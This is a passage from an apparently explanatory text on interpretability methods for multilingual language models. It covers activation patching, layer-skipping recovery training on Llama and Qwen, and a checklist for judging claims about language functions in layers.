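Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, used patching to find out why models answer a question correctly in English but not in another language. Llama 3.1 8B answered 723 of Belebele's 900 questions correctly in English and 624 in Italian. The researchers took the 148 questions that it got right in English and wrong in Italian, and did the following at each layer:

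1. They ran the English version and saved the vector at one of the last two tokens of the prompt.
2. They ran the Italian version and replaced the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers run and checked whether the model now preferred the right answer letter.

Patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. Given a suitable vector, the later layers could evidently produce many of the correct answers, so the errors in the Italian run must have arisen earlier.

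But the English vector might carry only the letter "B". To check, the researchers also patched in vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. By their count, 41.2% of the Italian answers could be corrected only with the matching question. The other 27.7% are weak evidence that meaning mattered. A patch that only disrupted the first wrong answer would also produce the correct letter about a third of the time, because three letters would remain.

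The control matters most near the last layer. Patching the last token at that layer corrected almost every answer, but this shows only that the copying worked, because the only remaining step was to convert the English vector into a letter.

The model may come to understand Italian before layer 14, because the copied vector depends on every earlier layer, and the missing step could have occurred in any of them. The experiment also could not detect a failure to write Italian, because the answers were the same Latin letters in every language.

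Patching could also help with the Spanish example. Copying all of the intact model's vectors into layer 21 would just undo the skip. A better test would copy one vector from an unrelated prompt for a Spanish answer, at a depth where this changes the language but not the content. If the damaged model then gives its own answer in Spanish, the later layers can still produce Spanish and lacked only the signal to do so. A vector from a prompt for a German answer should likewise result in German.

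Patching results can also be misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that changing part of a vector can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use, though researchers dispute how often this happens. Estimates also become less reliable as the copied vector gets further from the original. A successful patch needs the same comparison with natural variation as an ablation does.

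### Recovery training as a test

If skipping a layer hurts performance only because the next layer receives unfamiliar input, a little training should let the remaining layers adjust. If the layer held a skill that the model now lacks, recovery should take much longer. Quick recovery therefore suggests that unfamiliar input was the problem, but it isn't proof, because the model may have relearned the skill or learned another way to do the task.

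Wibowo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Iterative Model Pruning*, show how hard recovery is to interpret. They removed eight layers from Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, each time using ten Wikipedia passages to find the layer whose removal changed the model's final vectors least. After each removal, they trained the shortened model to imitate the intact one, with one pass through a small text collection. They repeated the procedure with text in each of ten languages, and once without recovery training.

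The table gives scores averaged across the languages in each test. The model writes its own answer in XQuAD and chooses from given options in the other tests. In XNLI it decides whether one sentence follows from another, in XStoryCloze it picks the right ending to a story, and in XWinograd it identifies what a pronoun refers to. The last two columns give chance-corrected retention.

| Test | Intact | No recovery | Indonesian recovery | Retained, no recovery | Retained, Indonesian recovery |
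|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 38.78 | 3.19 | 13.27 | 8% | 34% |
| XNLI | 45.46 | 37.33 | 40.36 | 33% | 58% |
| XStoryCloze | 63.58 | 51.57 | 55.18 | 12% | 38% |
| XWinograd | 81.41 | 66.22 | 74.15 | 52% | 77% |

Guessing gives 33.3 on XNLI, so the model without recovery kept only a third of its above-chance performance there.

"Cross-lingual" in this study refers to the language of the recovery text. The tests were mostly monolingual, and none measured translation. XQuAD contains no Indonesian, so Indonesian text cannot have taught the model the languages of that test. It probably restored something that several languages share, such as the fit between neighbouring layers or the general ability to find an answer in a passage.

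Llama's recovery also does not appear to have come from gradually relearning lost skills, because more training text did not help. Increasing the English recovery text from 2.5 million to 23.8 million tokens left its average over six tests almost unchanged, at 47.4 and 47.2. However, recovery training updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the model could learn. Most of the lost XQuAD performance never came back, and the experiment does not show whether restoring it would require the missing layers or better training.

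The choice of recovery language mattered, but the results do not show why. In Llama, Indonesian gave the best average, at 48.58, just ahead of Chinese at 48.56. In Qwen2.5-7B, Japanese text raised XQuAD from 5.01 to 13.36, while English text raised it only to 5.09. Every figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The researchers also used the same language to choose which layers to remove and to train the model, so models trained on different languages may have lost different layers. The amount of text also varied, from 2.5 million tokens in English to 9.0 million in Hindi.

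If a model still performs poorly when fine-tuned after layer skipping, the skipped layers were not necessarily the only ones that could do the task, because fine-tuning can itself lower scores. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on science questions after skipping some of its middle layers. Fine-tuning raised scores when they had skipped fewer than 30% of the layers but lowered them when they had skipped more.

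Recovery training is more informative when the training text cannot teach the missing skill. If a model can no longer write Hindi after layer skipping, a researcher could train it only on English. If fluent Hindi then returned, this would suggest that the skill had survived and the layers had only needed to readjust. If Hindi returned only after training on Hindi, the model might have either readjusted or relearned the skill. The intact model should receive the same training for comparison.

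### A checklist for claims about language functions

A claim that a layer serves a language function is more convincing if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does the model still do well on tasks that do not need that function, such as English questions and bare arithmetic?
2. Does removing the layer widen the gap between the two tasks more than removing most random layers, including ones that disturb the vector about as much?
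3. Does the result hold when the researcher inserts natural values instead of zeros, and does the next layer's input stay within its normal range?
4. Have the researchers checked whether later layers compensate more in one language than in the other?
5. Have they searched for backups by removing other layers as well, on both tasks?
6. Does putting back the relevant signal restore the function, while a matched control does not?
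7. If they retrained the model, did the intact model receive the same training, and have they ruled out that the text taught the missing skill?
8. Does the result hold across repeated runs and in a second model?
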